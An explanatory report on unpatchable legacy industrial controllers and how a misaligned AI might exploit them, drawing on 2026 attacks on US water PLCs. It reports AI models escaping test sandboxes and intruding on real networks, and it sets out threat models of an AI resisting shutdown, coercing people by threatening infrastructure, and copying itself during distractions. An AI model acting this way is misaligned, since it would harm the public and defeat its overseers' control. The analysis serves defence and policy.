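# Unpatchable legacy systems as a persistent attack surface for misaligned AI

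## What makes a system unpatchable?

A system is unpatchable when it has a security flaw that has no fix, or whose fix nobody can install in practice. A legacy system is equipment still in use that its maker no longer supports or that predates current security requirements. Power stations, waterworks, hospitals and telephone networks depend on machines with small computers inside them, and many of these machines run for decades. Researchers regularly find security flaws in them. An office computer typically downloads a fix within days or weeks, but much of this older equipment gets one years late or never.

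Owners of such equipment have long worried about criminals and hostile states. AI adds to the threat because it has become good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A misaligned AI is one that pursues ends its developers and operators did not intend and would not approve. It could exploit weaknesses in old infrastructure that stay open even if defenders have equally capable AI. Lee (2026), in *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities*, expects AI to keep finding flaws that are difficult or effectively impossible to patch. Lee writes for Cisco Talos, the research arm of a company that sells the kind of firewall the article recommends, but government agencies without that commercial interest describe the equipment similarly.

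### A pump controller in a small waterworks

A town might store its drinking water in a tank on a hill. A sensor measures the water level, and a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, starts a pump whenever the level falls below a figure the operators have chosen. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), the main guidance on the subject from the US standards institute NIST, calls this arrangement a control loop, in which a controller uses a sensor's measurements to operate an actuator such as a motor, valve or breaker. PLCs in real waterworks also dose chemicals, gather data for regulators and raise alarms, according to *Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs used in Water and Wastewater Systems* (2023), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

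The pump controller is part of operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that sense and control physical equipment, as opposed to office information technology (IT). It runs on firmware, which is software stored in the device that operates its hardware and rarely or never changes. If this firmware accepts a command to stop the pump without checking who sent it, that weakness is a vulnerability. An exploit is a program or series of steps that uses the vulnerability to make the device do something its owner does not want. A patch is code that corrects the vulnerability.

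End of support is the date after which a maker issues no more security updates for a product. *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet by CISA, the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, defines the term for devices such as routers and firewalls to mean that the maker no longer sends out fixes and no longer monitors the product for defects. Once the maker has stopped looking, a short list of known flaws may only mean that few people have searched for them.

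### Equipment that outlives its support

Stouffer and colleagues at NIST put the life of a typical IT component at three to five years and that of OT at 10 to 15 years, "and sometimes longer". According to LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026), which are university course notes, the operating phase often lasts 15 to 30 years. *You Can't Patch a Running Plant* (Solsona Zea, Moreno González and Stockinger, 2026) gives the same range for how long a plant stays tied to one vendor's firmware, though all three authors work for a firm that sells OT security services. Rockwell Automation, which makes controllers and profits when customers replace them, writes that many controllers date from 20 or 30 years ago. None of these figures is backed by a count of equipment. Even NIST's range, the most cautious, is about three times the life of a typical IT component.

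The mismatch arises because industrial equipment outlasts the support for its software. Pumps and turbines wear out slowly, and an owner who buys a controller as part of a plant expects it to last about as long as the plant does. Control equipment once ran on specialised hardware and software, but makers have since moved to ordinary operating systems and network technology, which are cheap and widely available. Support for an operating system written for the office market ends on that market's schedule, while the plant is still running. According to *‘Legacy’ cyber risk*, an article in the trade magazine Smart Industry, some OT still runs Windows NT, which lost its support in 2004.

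Replacing only the computer is rarely simple, because its software often does a job specific to that site and only one vendor may be able to service it. The maker has little reason to keep engineers working on a model it no longer sells.

### Why a flaw stays

NIST's *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* lists "unpatchable assets" as one of four situations every organisation should plan for, alongside routine patching, emergency patching and emergency workarounds. A device may be unpatchable for physical, legal or financial reasons, and a remedy for one kind of problem may not work for another.

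The simplest reason a system can't be patched is that its maker has ended support or gone out of business. Routers and firewalls are a common example, and CISA warns that state-backed attackers use unsupported ones to enter networks whose other equipment is up to date. The obstacle is mainly economic, because someone could still write the patch. The NIST guidance in CSF Tools' *SA-22* suggests that organisations develop their own fixes for critical components or pay an outside firm for continued support. A small waterworks is unlikely to manage either, and it also has no access to the source code of its PLC, which remains the maker's property.

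Other flaws lie in the design. The engineers who wrote many industrial protocols, the rules by which devices exchange messages, assumed that everyone on the local network was trustworthy. An older PLC may therefore obey any well-formed command, whoever sends it. Specialists call such a device "insecure by design" because it works as specified but the specification lacks a basic protection. Patching one controller does not help much, because the control room and every other device that uses the protocol would have to change with it. The obstacle is therefore mostly economic, but it can also be physical, since Stouffer and colleagues note that older devices may lack the computing resources to run encryption or other modern protections.

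A flaw in such a basic check can last for years, as it has in Rockwell's Logix family of PLCs. In February 2021 the company disclosed a way around the controllers' authentication, the step that confirms who is connecting. Rockwell Automation's *CVE-2021-22681* (2021), an advisory last revised in March 2026, still lists "Corrected" as "No" and offers only a workaround, which adds protections around the controllers without repairing them. By then attackers had used the flaw, and CISA gave US federal agencies until 26 March to deal with it, according to SecurityWeek's *Rockwell Vulnerability Allowing Remote ICS Hacking Exploited in Attacks*.

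Sometimes a system can't be patched because of its hardware. Code in read-only memory stays there for the life of the chip, and many processors run their first start-up instructions from such memory. Other devices have no means of receiving an update. In SecurityWeek's *Legacy Systems, Real-World Impacts*, a research head at the security company runZero describes vulnerable circuit boards on oil fields hundreds of miles away, some of which nobody can reprogram. The owner then has to buy new hardware without knowing whether it will work with the rest of the control system.

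Laws and contracts hold back updates to equipment that protects life. A safety instrumented system, for example, monitors an industrial process, such as a refinery's, and brings it to a safe state when a reading passes a set limit. Anyone who changes the system's software may have to show again that it still does this. NIST notes that manufacturers in highly regulated sectors may make customers wait for testing and certification, and that customers who install an update early risk losing their warranty and future support. Security rules can also cause delay, because an organisation that must use government-validated encryption cannot move to a new version until that version is validated. This caution is reasonable because a patch can remove a vulnerability but introduce a larger safety risk, as Stouffer and colleagues warn, or cause a control program to lose some of its functions.

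Some equipment is hard to patch because it has to run day and night, such as a distributed control system, the group of linked controllers that runs a refinery or a power station. Its owner often has to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead, and restarting a component, a normal last step in patching an office computer, may be unacceptable. Solsona Zea and colleagues describe plants where maintenance windows come months apart, or only at the annual shutdown. The constraint is partly physical, since some processes cannot halt abruptly without damage, but much of it is economic. "Almost nobody has a spare backup factory," as the runZero researcher puts it, although a plant with duplicate controllers may be able to update one while the other runs the process.

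These obstacles can occur together in one device. The town's pump controller might use a protocol without authentication, come from a maker that no longer supports the model, and drive the town's only pump. A new patch would then solve only one of the three problems.

### Unpatched, reachable, consequential

A device is unpatched, rather than unpatchable, when a usable fix exists but nobody has installed it. The owner may be short of staff or may not know the device is on the network. AI that writes and tests fixes faster can help defenders shorten the life of an unpatched flaw, but it cannot patch a chip that accepts no new code.

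The line between unpatched and unpatchable systems is not always clear. NIST's unpatchable category includes systems that "cannot be easily patched" and machines that must run for long periods without a break, so an owner could put a refinery controller in it even if a fix is available and the next shutdown is eleven months away. It seems clearer to call that controller unpatched with a long delay, and to reserve "unpatchable" for equipment that has no date on which a fix could be installed. Figures that mix the two will overstate how much equipment cannot be patched.

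Even a permanent flaw does harm only under certain conditions. A device is exploitable if an attacker can compromise it, reachable if the attacker can get to it, and consequential if compromising it causes serious harm. A device can have any one of these properties without the others.

In November 2023 CISA reported that attackers had broken into a programmable logic controller (PLC) at a US water facility, probably because of poor password security and a direct connection to the internet. The water authority immediately took the system offline and switched to manual operation, and CISA knew of no risk to the town's drinking water. The controller could be patched. CISA advised using stronger passwords and disconnecting it from the open internet, and from that December also advised installing the manufacturer's latest software.

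NIST's patching guide describes a group of "legacy OT assets" that have no software left to patch and would have a high impact if compromised. Their existing protections are network isolation and physical security, so they depend on keeping attackers from reaching the equipment.

Reach is also the property that has changed most. OT systems were isolated at first, but Stouffer and colleagues observe that ordinary network technology and remote access have made them much less so. The Virginia Department of Health has relayed to water systems a warning about continuing attacks on internet-connected PLCs and advice to limit the devices' exposure. Owners can follow that advice without waiting for the manufacturer. In *AI Attacks on OT*, a December 2026 post from Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that advises such owners, Patrick Miller argues that when OT can't be patched within three days, the only timeline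 its owner controls is how long it stays exposed to the internet.

The consequences of attacking a device depend on what it does and what else relies on it. An attacker does not always need to take control of industrial equipment, since stopping it can be enough to halt production or endanger people. Even a small component can matter. Stouffer and colleagues describe how the failure of a microwave link used to supervise power lines could take a large generator offline, unbalance the grid and black out a wide area, including its water treatment. The number of unpatched devices is therefore a poor measure of the danger without knowing which devices they are.

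### Schneier's division

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software vulnerabilities and turn them into working exploits without expert guidance. The security writer Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan responded with an essay on Schneier on Security, *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*. They sort systems by whether anyone can patch them and by how easily anyone can confirm and reproduce a suspected flaw.

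Flaws in web applications that run in the cloud on standard software may be hard to find, but engineers can verify them easily and release a fix quickly. Flaws in large distributed systems, in which thousands of services run side by side, are hard to verify because one that looks obvious in the code may turn out to be a false alarm in operation. Internet-connected household appliances and industrial equipment have flaws that are easy to find and fairly easy to verify, but hard or impossible to patch.

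The recommended defense depends on the type of system. For software they can patch, developers should have AI agents repeatedly test exploits against a working copy until only real flaws and confirmed fixes remain. In interconnected systems, each component should have only the access it needs (least privilege), and engineers should be able to trace what happens between components. Systems that are unpatchable or hard to verify should sit inside more restrictive layers, such as a firewall that its owner constantly updates. The flaw remains exploitable, but these layers make it harder for an attacker to reach.

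Schneier and Raghavan say that the flaws in industrial equipment are easy to find "even without powerful AI". If so, AI's ability to find flaws matters less for a PLC than for a web browser, where flaws had survived years of expert attention. Against old equipment, AI could instead help attackers exploit known weaknesses faster and on a larger scale.

The two authors think that defence will probably win in the end, especially in phones, browsers and major internet services, after perhaps "a few years of constant hacks". They expect developers to patch software continuously from then on. But an unpatchable controller with fifteen years of service left will still have its flaw long after attacks on browsers have subsided, unless its owner replaces it first.

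## Why would a misaligned AI attack old equipment?

Criminals attack infrastructure for money, and states attack it to gain an advantage in a conflict. A misaligned AI might attack it too, but the argument that it would depends on five premises:

1. An AI comes to pursue ends that its developers did not intend.
2. It gains access to networks where it has no permission to be.
3. It has the skill to compromise industrial equipment.
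4. Harming infrastructure, or threatening to, serves its ends.
5. Old equipment gives it a way to do this that stays open.

There is fairly good evidence that AI systems can pursue unintended goals and gain unauthorised access, but little evidence that an AI would gain anything by stopping a pump.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research for policymakers, breaks the problem down in a similar way. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require systems that are able to undermine human control, are inclined to do so, and are deployed where they have the opportunity. Energy grids are one of its examples of a critical environment. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that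 AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

### Unintended ends, access and skill

Developers cannot fully predict what behaviour a model will learn in training. Sometimes they reward the wrong thing. In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. A model can also learn the wrong lesson from good training data. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Both systems learned behaviour their developers did not intend, although neither sought power.

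Two incidents in July 2026 involved real networks. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had left an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs.

In both cases the models were trying to complete a cybersecurity test. OpenAI described their aim as "a rather narrow testing goal", and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The incidents show that AI systems can intrude on other people's networks without anyone intending it, but they are not evidence that the models were targeting infrastructure or seeking power.

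AISI's figures do not measure a general rate of misbehaviour either, because the institute had switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, some of the tasks had faulty instructions, and most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. AISI cannot yet tell how far the agents were treating their targets as part of a fictional test.

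Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* that the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face incident had already escaped from other test environments, though without entering another company's systems. Anthropic had reported a similar escape by its Mythos model.

The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, assesses whether agents working inside AI companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). Starting one is easier than keeping it running once the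 developer is looking for it.

These findings have made part of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* out of date. The report, published in February, concluded that AI systems could not yet operate autonomously for long enough to cause a loss of control. Its evidence on self-replication came from models released in 2025 or earlier.

OpenAI concluded that the attack skills its models had shown in simulations also work in real-world settings. However, the models entered ordinary IT systems, so their skill against PLCs needs to be tested separately.

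*Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, by Vermeer and Heitzenrater of the US research organisation RAND, argues that physics, mathematics and the amount of computation required would constrain even an AI far more intelligent than any human. Well-designed safeguards might therefore delay its actions, block some of them and make others easier to detect. Vermeer and Heitzenrater present this as a hypothesis to test. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that RAND is too optimistic about protecting infrastructure from such an AI, but adds that success would also be valuable against human misuse of AI. Vermeer and Heitzenrater's approach is hard to apply to old equipment because several of their safeguards rely on encryption, which many old controllers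 cannot run.

### What an attack could achieve

Misaligned AIs with many different goals might resist shutdown, because an AI can't pursue its goal once it has stopped running. Arguments that a misaligned AI would attack infrastructure usually start from this point. Such an attack could help the AI in several ways.

One possible motive is coercion. An AI could threaten to stop a city's water pumps unless its developer left it running. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions offensive abilities that could deter people from trying to regain control. But a threat only works if people know about it and believe it, so the AI would have to reveal itself and probably give a demonstration. A government might respond by shutting down computers, including ones the AI had not reached.

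A misaligned AI could attack old equipment to create a distraction, and it would not need to announce the attack. Faults at dozens of waterworks would keep engineers and government agencies busy while the AI copied itself elsewhere. Old machinery breaks down anyway, so operators might take some time to suspect an attack.

An AI could also hinder the human response directly by disrupting the power and communications needed to organise it. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three last-resort responses to an AI that has spread around the world: detonating nuclear weapons at high altitude to damage electronics, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialised AI to hunt the rogue one. None is likely to be reliable. Covering the contiguous United States with a strong enough electromagnetic pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations,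 and the buildings that house computers would weaken its effect. The pulse and the internet shutdown would also damage services that people need to fight the AI. If the AI had already disrupted those services, such responses would be even harder to justify.

Vermeer considers only the most extreme incidents and leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, which would probably be important in any real response.

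In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer describes a project he led at RAND that also studied whether AI could cause human extinction. The team began with the hypothesis that no scenario would make AI a conclusive extinction threat. After looking at nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change, the team concluded that it would be very hard, but not impossible, for AI to cause extinction. The AI would need to aim for extinction, control the key physical systems, persuade people to help it, hide its actions, and keep going without human support.

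Old control equipment could help an AI meet only one of these four conditions, control of physical systems such as chemical plants. But much smaller attacks don't have to meet all four. An AI could cut off a town's water even if it couldn't survive the collapse of society. The study examined only whether an attempt could succeed, not how likely an AI is to try.

An AI might also damage infrastructure without having any use for the damage. The models in the July incidents used other people's systems to try to solve a test. An agent with a similarly narrow task inside a utility's network might send an old controller a command that stops a pump because it was trying various ways to finish the task. Equipment that is insecure by design would execute that command. Such an accident is much closer to what OpenAI and AISI observed than a plan to coerce someone would be.

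### Two meanings of "persistent"

Old equipment often has flaws that nobody ever fixes, such as the one in Rockwell's controllers, but such a flaw doesn't necessarily give an intruder permanent access. The owner may be able to remove the intruder in an afternoon by disconnecting the controller and restoring its program. An intruder can also keep access after a flaw is patched, for instance by stealing a password beforehand.

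Unpatchable flaws and infrequent software checks make each other worse. A misaligned AI that loses access to a device can use the same flaw to return as soon as it finds a route back, and the owner may not notice the intrusion if nobody regularly checks the device's software.

People could end the July incidents because they controlled the computers the models ran on. AISI stopped all its test runs within an hour of an alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and later agents had reused things an earlier one left behind. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but OpenAI's on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue.

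A model would be much harder to remove if it had copied its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to computers its developer did not control. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are building emergency shutdown measures, but that researchers do not know whether these would stop a system designed to evade them.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes incidents where regaining control is extremely costly from those where it is impossible. For the impossible cases, Gruetzemacher recommends investing immediately in resilience to restrict an AI's attack surface, meaning all the points where it could break in. For unpatchable equipment, this involves blocking access to the device or replacing it.

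### How an AI would differ from a human attacker

A government that blacks out another country's cities risks retaliation, and a criminal risks prison. A misaligned AI has no territory to defend, and the law cannot punish it. Dan Hendrycks writes in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* that powerful nations can deter each other but that robust deterrence does not work on non-state actors. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an article published by Rep. Lieu's office, notes that the OpenAI models' conduct would have been a felony if a human had done it.

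A misaligned AI could still lose its chance to pursue its goal if its developers retrained it or switched it off. That risk might discourage it from attacking, or lead it to hide its activity better. Vermeer thinks deterring, coercing or persuading a rogue AI could be critical to an overall strategy, but does not analyse how to do it.

It is harder to say whether an AI would be patient. Unpatchable equipment suits a patient attacker especially well, since the same flaw may still be there ten years later. Criminals generally want to be paid soon, while a state can keep its access to a network for years in case of war. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a LessWrong reply to RAND's study, argues that an AI that had already taken control would have no reason to hurry. An AI that had not taken control might have very little time, because developers often replace their models.

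The number of experts limits what human attackers can do, because industrial sites differ and someone has to work out what each controller does before using it to cause a particular kind of damage. An AI could run many copies of itself and study hundreds of waterworks at once. Small utilities would then lose any protection they get from not being worth an expert's time. However, the copies would need a lot of computing power, and whoever pays for it might notice. The copies might also all make the same mistakes, a problem that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises for groups of agents built on one model.

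Victims may struggle to tell whether a state or an AI attacked them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a crisis exercise run four times at RAND with policy analysts and current and former US officials. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. The players thought an attack by China would be an act of war and call for an assertive response, including in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks and stop it spreading, which the United States could hardly seek while confronting China.

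Halfway through, the players learned that AI agents were behind the attack. Many thought an effective response might by then be nearly impossible. The players identified some measures that would help whoever the attacker was, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also wanted secure communications and backup systems in place before a crisis. Smith and colleagues wrote the AI attack into the scenario, so the exercise is evidence of how officials might react to such an attack, not of whether one would happen.

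In the Hugging Face incident, a small real test of attribution, the company could tell that an AI agent had broken in but not whose it was. Its co-founder suspected a leading AI laboratory because the attack was so sophisticated (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). OpenAI publicly identified its own models five days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. If an AI were running secretly on someone else's computers, there might be no developer with records to check.

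An AI also depends on electricity and data centres, possibly in the country it is attacking, whereas a foreign government can black out another country's grid without losing its own power. This dependence is easiest to exploit while a model runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer can turn those off. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments strengthen the protection of model weights, which would help to prevent the model from being copied to other computers.

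### Objections

The most obvious objection is that an AI dependent on the grid has a reason to spare it. Data centres have backup generators, but these need fuel, and power stations need people to run and repair them. An AI that caused a long national blackout would probably disable itself. This is a strong argument against the most dramatic scenarios, at least until machines can maintain the power supply without human help.

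The objection that an AI would not attack infrastructure it needs to run is weaker against smaller attacks. A waterworks, a hospital or a local substation can fail without affecting a data centre hundreds of miles away. An AI might also threaten a wider blackout without intending to cause one, although the threat would be less believable if carrying it out meant shutting itself down. The objection also assumes that the AI plans for its own survival, but a model fixed on a narrow task might damage the power supply without considering the consequences for itself.

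An AI model can operate an old device that has too little computing power to host it. For example, it can run in a data centre and send commands to a pump controller over a network. Because the model cannot hide on the device itself, cutting the device's connection would stop the model from sending it further commands, though a small program that the model had already installed might keep running.

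An AI that can find new flaws in modern software could still have a reason to attack old equipment, because a flaw in an unpatchable controller remains usable after everyone knows about it. Makers of modern software usually repair a flaw once they learn of it, and each time an attacker uses a new flaw, someone may notice. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI told the maker of the affected software about a previously unknown flaw that its models had found, and began working with the company on a patch. New flaws like this may be enough for a single surprise attack, but an attacker that relied on them for longer would have to keep finding more.

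In a single attack, an AI could enter a utility through a new flaw in its firewall and then send commands to the old controller behind it. The utility could patch the firewall within days of discovering the break-in, but the controller would still accept commands from the next intruder that reached it.

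## Which industrial control systems cannot be fixed, and what has been done to them?

Between December 2025 and July 2026, attackers disrupted industrial controllers in the United States and Poland, and a cyberattack reportedly shut down a small power plant in Britain. As far as anyone knows, people directed these attacks, but the incidents are the best recent evidence of what an attacker can do with old control equipment. Where investigators have published details, the attackers mostly got in through an exposed connection or a weak password, then used functions intended for the equipment's owner.

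### How a controller takes orders

The pump controller in a small waterworks, a programmable logic controller (PLC), usually works with two other computers. Staff use an operator screen, or human-machine interface (HMI), to check the tank level and start or stop the pump. At larger utilities, the HMI displays data from a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which is connected to the PLCs (CISA, 2024). An engineer uses the second computer, an engineering workstation with the PLC maker's programming software, to write the control program, often in a graphical language called ladder logic. The engineer then loads the program into the PLC as part of a project file that also holds the device's settings.

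If an operator wants the pump to start at a lower water level, the HMI sends the PLC a message that changes one stored number. If the utility adds a second pump, an engineer has to change the program. The PLC runs the program without the HMI, so the pump keeps working if the HMI screen fails, but the staff can no longer see what it is doing. An attacker who can send the same messages can change the number or the program, or cut off the HMI.

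Under many industrial protocols, a PLC cannot distinguish an engineer's messages from an attacker's. One such protocol is Modbus, which dates from 1979 and is still common. A basic Modbus message on a serial cable contains the target device's number, the action required, any data, and an error check. The error check can detect corruption from electrical noise, but not an unauthorized sender. That was enough when a cable linked a few machines in a locked building, but manufacturers later began sending the same kinds of message over ordinary networks. Newer versions of several protocols include authentication, but it only works if the devices at both ends support it.

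Many Rockwell controllers use a protocol called EtherNet/IP. According to Forescout, which sells OT security products, exposing this protocol to the internet can let a stranger read information from a device or change its configuration, depending on how the owner has set it up. EtherNet/IP accounts for 22% of the OT traffic that reaches the decoy devices Forescout runs to observe attackers.

### Certified products with missing protections

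In June 2022 Forescout published OT:ICEFALL, a collection of 56 vulnerabilities in products from ten makers of industrial equipment. Many were design flaws, such as protocols without authentication, login checks that were easy to bypass, and devices that accepted new firmware without verifying its source. Despite these flaws, about three-quarters of the affected product families had some form of security certification.

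Forescout's explanation was that certifiers often examine a limited part of a product and test whether its security functions work as described. A product can pass even if the protocol engineers use to program it has no authentication. The results show that a certificate is poor evidence that a particular controller checks who is sending a command. They cannot show what share of all certified equipment is insecure by design, because the researchers chose which products to examine.

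Some of the 56 vulnerabilities could be patched. A maker can repair a badly written login check with new firmware, for example. In a retrospective a year later, Forescout reported that makers often released incomplete patches, which left related flaws for other researchers to find. An owner who had scheduled an outage to install a patch might therefore have to schedule another.

### Converters that put old machines online

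Many old machines have only a serial port. An owner can connect one to a modern network with a serial-to-network converter, a small box that wraps each serial message in a network packet and unwraps the replies. Staff can then read a meter or operate a breaker from another building, without replacing a machine that still works. But the old machine still receives the same serial messages, and it has no way to distinguish one sent from the next room from one sent from another country.

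The converter is also a small computer with its own firmware and password. In its BRIDGE:BREAK research (2026), Forescout reported security flaws in such converters. An attacker who took over a converter could alter the readings sent to operators or the commands sent to the machine. The owner may be able to patch or replace the converter even when the machine behind it is unpatchable, but a fully patched converter will still pass on a harmful command if the sender has permission to use the converter.

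Attackers can also do damage just by disabling converters. *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, by Poland's computer emergency response team, CERT Polska, describes how attackers at a heating plant changed the settings of seven converters so that nobody could reach them over the network. They also changed the passwords, probably to slow the repair.

### Altered programs in American plants

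On 7 April 2026, US agencies warned that a group affiliated with Iran was disrupting programmable logic controllers at water, energy and local government organisations. Their joint advisory, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury, 2026), dates the disruption to at least March and links the escalation to Iran's hostilities with the United States and Israel. An update on 22 July added Schneider Electric and Siemens controllers to the list of targets, which already included Rockwell models.

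The attackers copied project files from the controllers, changed or deleted parts of the programs, and falsified data on operators' screens. Some of their changes disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could become unsafe without anyone being warned. At one site they loaded a program that kept the normal control functions but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. This is more worrying than stopping a pump, because somebody would soon notice a stopped pump. The agencies reported that some victims lost money and had their operations disrupted, but they reported no injuries.

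The agencies blamed misconfigured controllers that were open to the internet, and noted that they were "not highlighting a new vulnerability". The uncorrected Rockwell flaw from 2021 may still have played a part, because it affects the Logix family and the attackers' targets included Rockwell's CompactLogix controllers. Forescout describes it as the only vulnerability in Rockwell's controllers that attackers are known to have exploited.

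The agencies have not said whether the Iranian-affiliated group used this flaw. If it did, the inability to patch the flaw contributed directly to some of the disruption. But the group would not have needed the flaw against a controller that let anyone connect, and removing a controller's route to the internet would have prevented the group from exploiting the flaw from there.

An earlier campaign suggests that damage can last for years even when a repair is available. Starting in November 2023, a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards compromised at least 75 controllers made by Unitronics, the type involved in that month's break-in at a US water facility. The attackers replaced the controllers' programs with their own, and the FBI, CISA and the other agencies still see this malicious code. If some of it has been running since 2023, the owners have left it in place for more than two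 years on equipment they could have updated and reprogrammed.

### The water attacks of July 2026

A larger wave of attacks began five days after the advisory's update. *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (FBI and EPA, 2026), a notice published on 30 July, reports incidents at water utilities in at least seven states since 27 July. The attackers targeted the MicroLogix 1100 and 1400, two old models of small Rockwell controller. They changed the devices' network addresses and passwords, which locked out the operators.

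Some utilities lost water pressure and some had flooding. Low pressure is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes. In an alert the same day, CISA reported that the activity had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. The severity at each site depended on the controller's model, whether it ran equipment or only monitored it, and whether staff could take over by hand.

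Minnesota reported a coordinated attack on more than 30 water systems. According to Forescout's summary of local reports, Braham's water plant controls were shut down, and the attack on Plymouth affected two water towers and 14 of its sewage pumping stations. None of the Minnesota cities reported a decline in water quality. Nine systems in Michigan and one wastewater station in South Dakota were also hit. *100+ Internet-Exposed Water Systems Faced Cyberattacks Last Month* (Alger, 2026) lists confirmed attacks in Alabama, Georgia and New Jersey.

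Estimates of the campaign's size grew over the following weeks. ABC News reported on 4 August that at least 12 states were affected, and CBS News confirmed the number two days later, according to Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities*. Forescout attributes this figure to the FBI and EPA, but the agencies' notice gives seven. CISA later said that attackers had targeted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems in July, as quoted in Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*. An unknown number of those systems had no disruption. Even so, Rob Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, said in NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) that he could not recall so many targets having their operations affected at once. He also knew of victims outside the water sector.

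The FBI and EPA did not name an attacker. The methods resemble those of the Iranian-affiliated group, but Forescout found no confirmed link between the two campaigns.

Contractors may have made the attackers' work easier. The FBI and EPA noticed that outside companies had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, so a method that worked at one utility could work at the next. A misaligned AI could also benefit from this, because it would need to study a contractor's setup only once even if twenty towns used it. Human attackers are already using AI against industrial equipment. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) reports that in August US officials warned about an AI-generated script aimed at a common device.

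### Would patches have stopped the water attacks?

On 3 August, Forescout found 4,407 Rockwell controllers worldwide that were reachable from the internet, 2,844 of them in the United States. Only 22 were in cities that the July campaign had hit, and Forescout could not confirm that attackers had compromised any of them. Fifteen of the 22 had neighbouring network addresses and the same GPS coordinates, so they may well belong to a single owner.

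These counts depend heavily on method. *Why Every Published Count of Exposed Rockwell PLCs Differs* (2026), from WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, describes an analysis by the security company Flare. Published figures for the same exposure in the United States ranged from about 1,512 to 4,148 because each group counted it differently. The trend within Forescout's data is probably more reliable. Its count fell by 47% between March 2020 and June 2026, from 7,814 to 4,169, which suggests that owners can reduce exposure much faster than they replace controllers.

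Forescout concluded that attackers could have caused the publicly reported effects without exploiting a software flaw. If a controller accepts configuration changes without authentication, anyone who can reach it can change its address and lock its owner out. Installing every available patch would not necessarily have prevented this.

Judging by their firmware versions, 19 of the 22 controllers also had an unpatched vulnerability in the MicroLogix 1400 that researchers disclosed in 2017. Forescout recommends newer firmware for that model where testing permits, so these devices could be patched. There is no evidence that the flaw played a part in July. Exploiting it requires an optional feature to be switched on, and CyberScoop notes that the researchers could not confirm that it was.

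The MicroLogix 1100 comes closer to being unpatchable. Rockwell discontinued it in April 2022, and Forescout expects no further patches. However, Forescout counted only 168 of them exposed in the United States, about 6% of the exposed controllers it found there, compared with 1,706 of the MicroLogix 1400. The Rockwell flaw from 2021 affects neither model, so it cannot explain the attacks on them.

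Exposure to the public internet was the main cause of the July attacks, but the controllers' insecure design made that exposure far more dangerous. Their protocol lets a stranger reconfigure them, a weakness that no ordinary patch removes. The owners also had protections that they were not using. The FBI and EPA wrote that the attackers had been "turning on and setting passwords", which implies that some controllers had a password function that was switched off. Passwords might not have kept the attackers out for long, because Forescout lists several known weaknesses in how these models handle them. Taking the controllers off the public internet would have blocked the route the attackers used, whatever the model or firmware.

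Some owners may not have known that their controllers were exposed. More than 70% of the American controllers that Forescout found were on mobile phone networks, which usually means someone had connected them through a cellular modem. CISA advised even utilities with mature security programmes to check their external connections, because operators, vendors and contractors all install such modems.

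### The attacks on Polish energy sites

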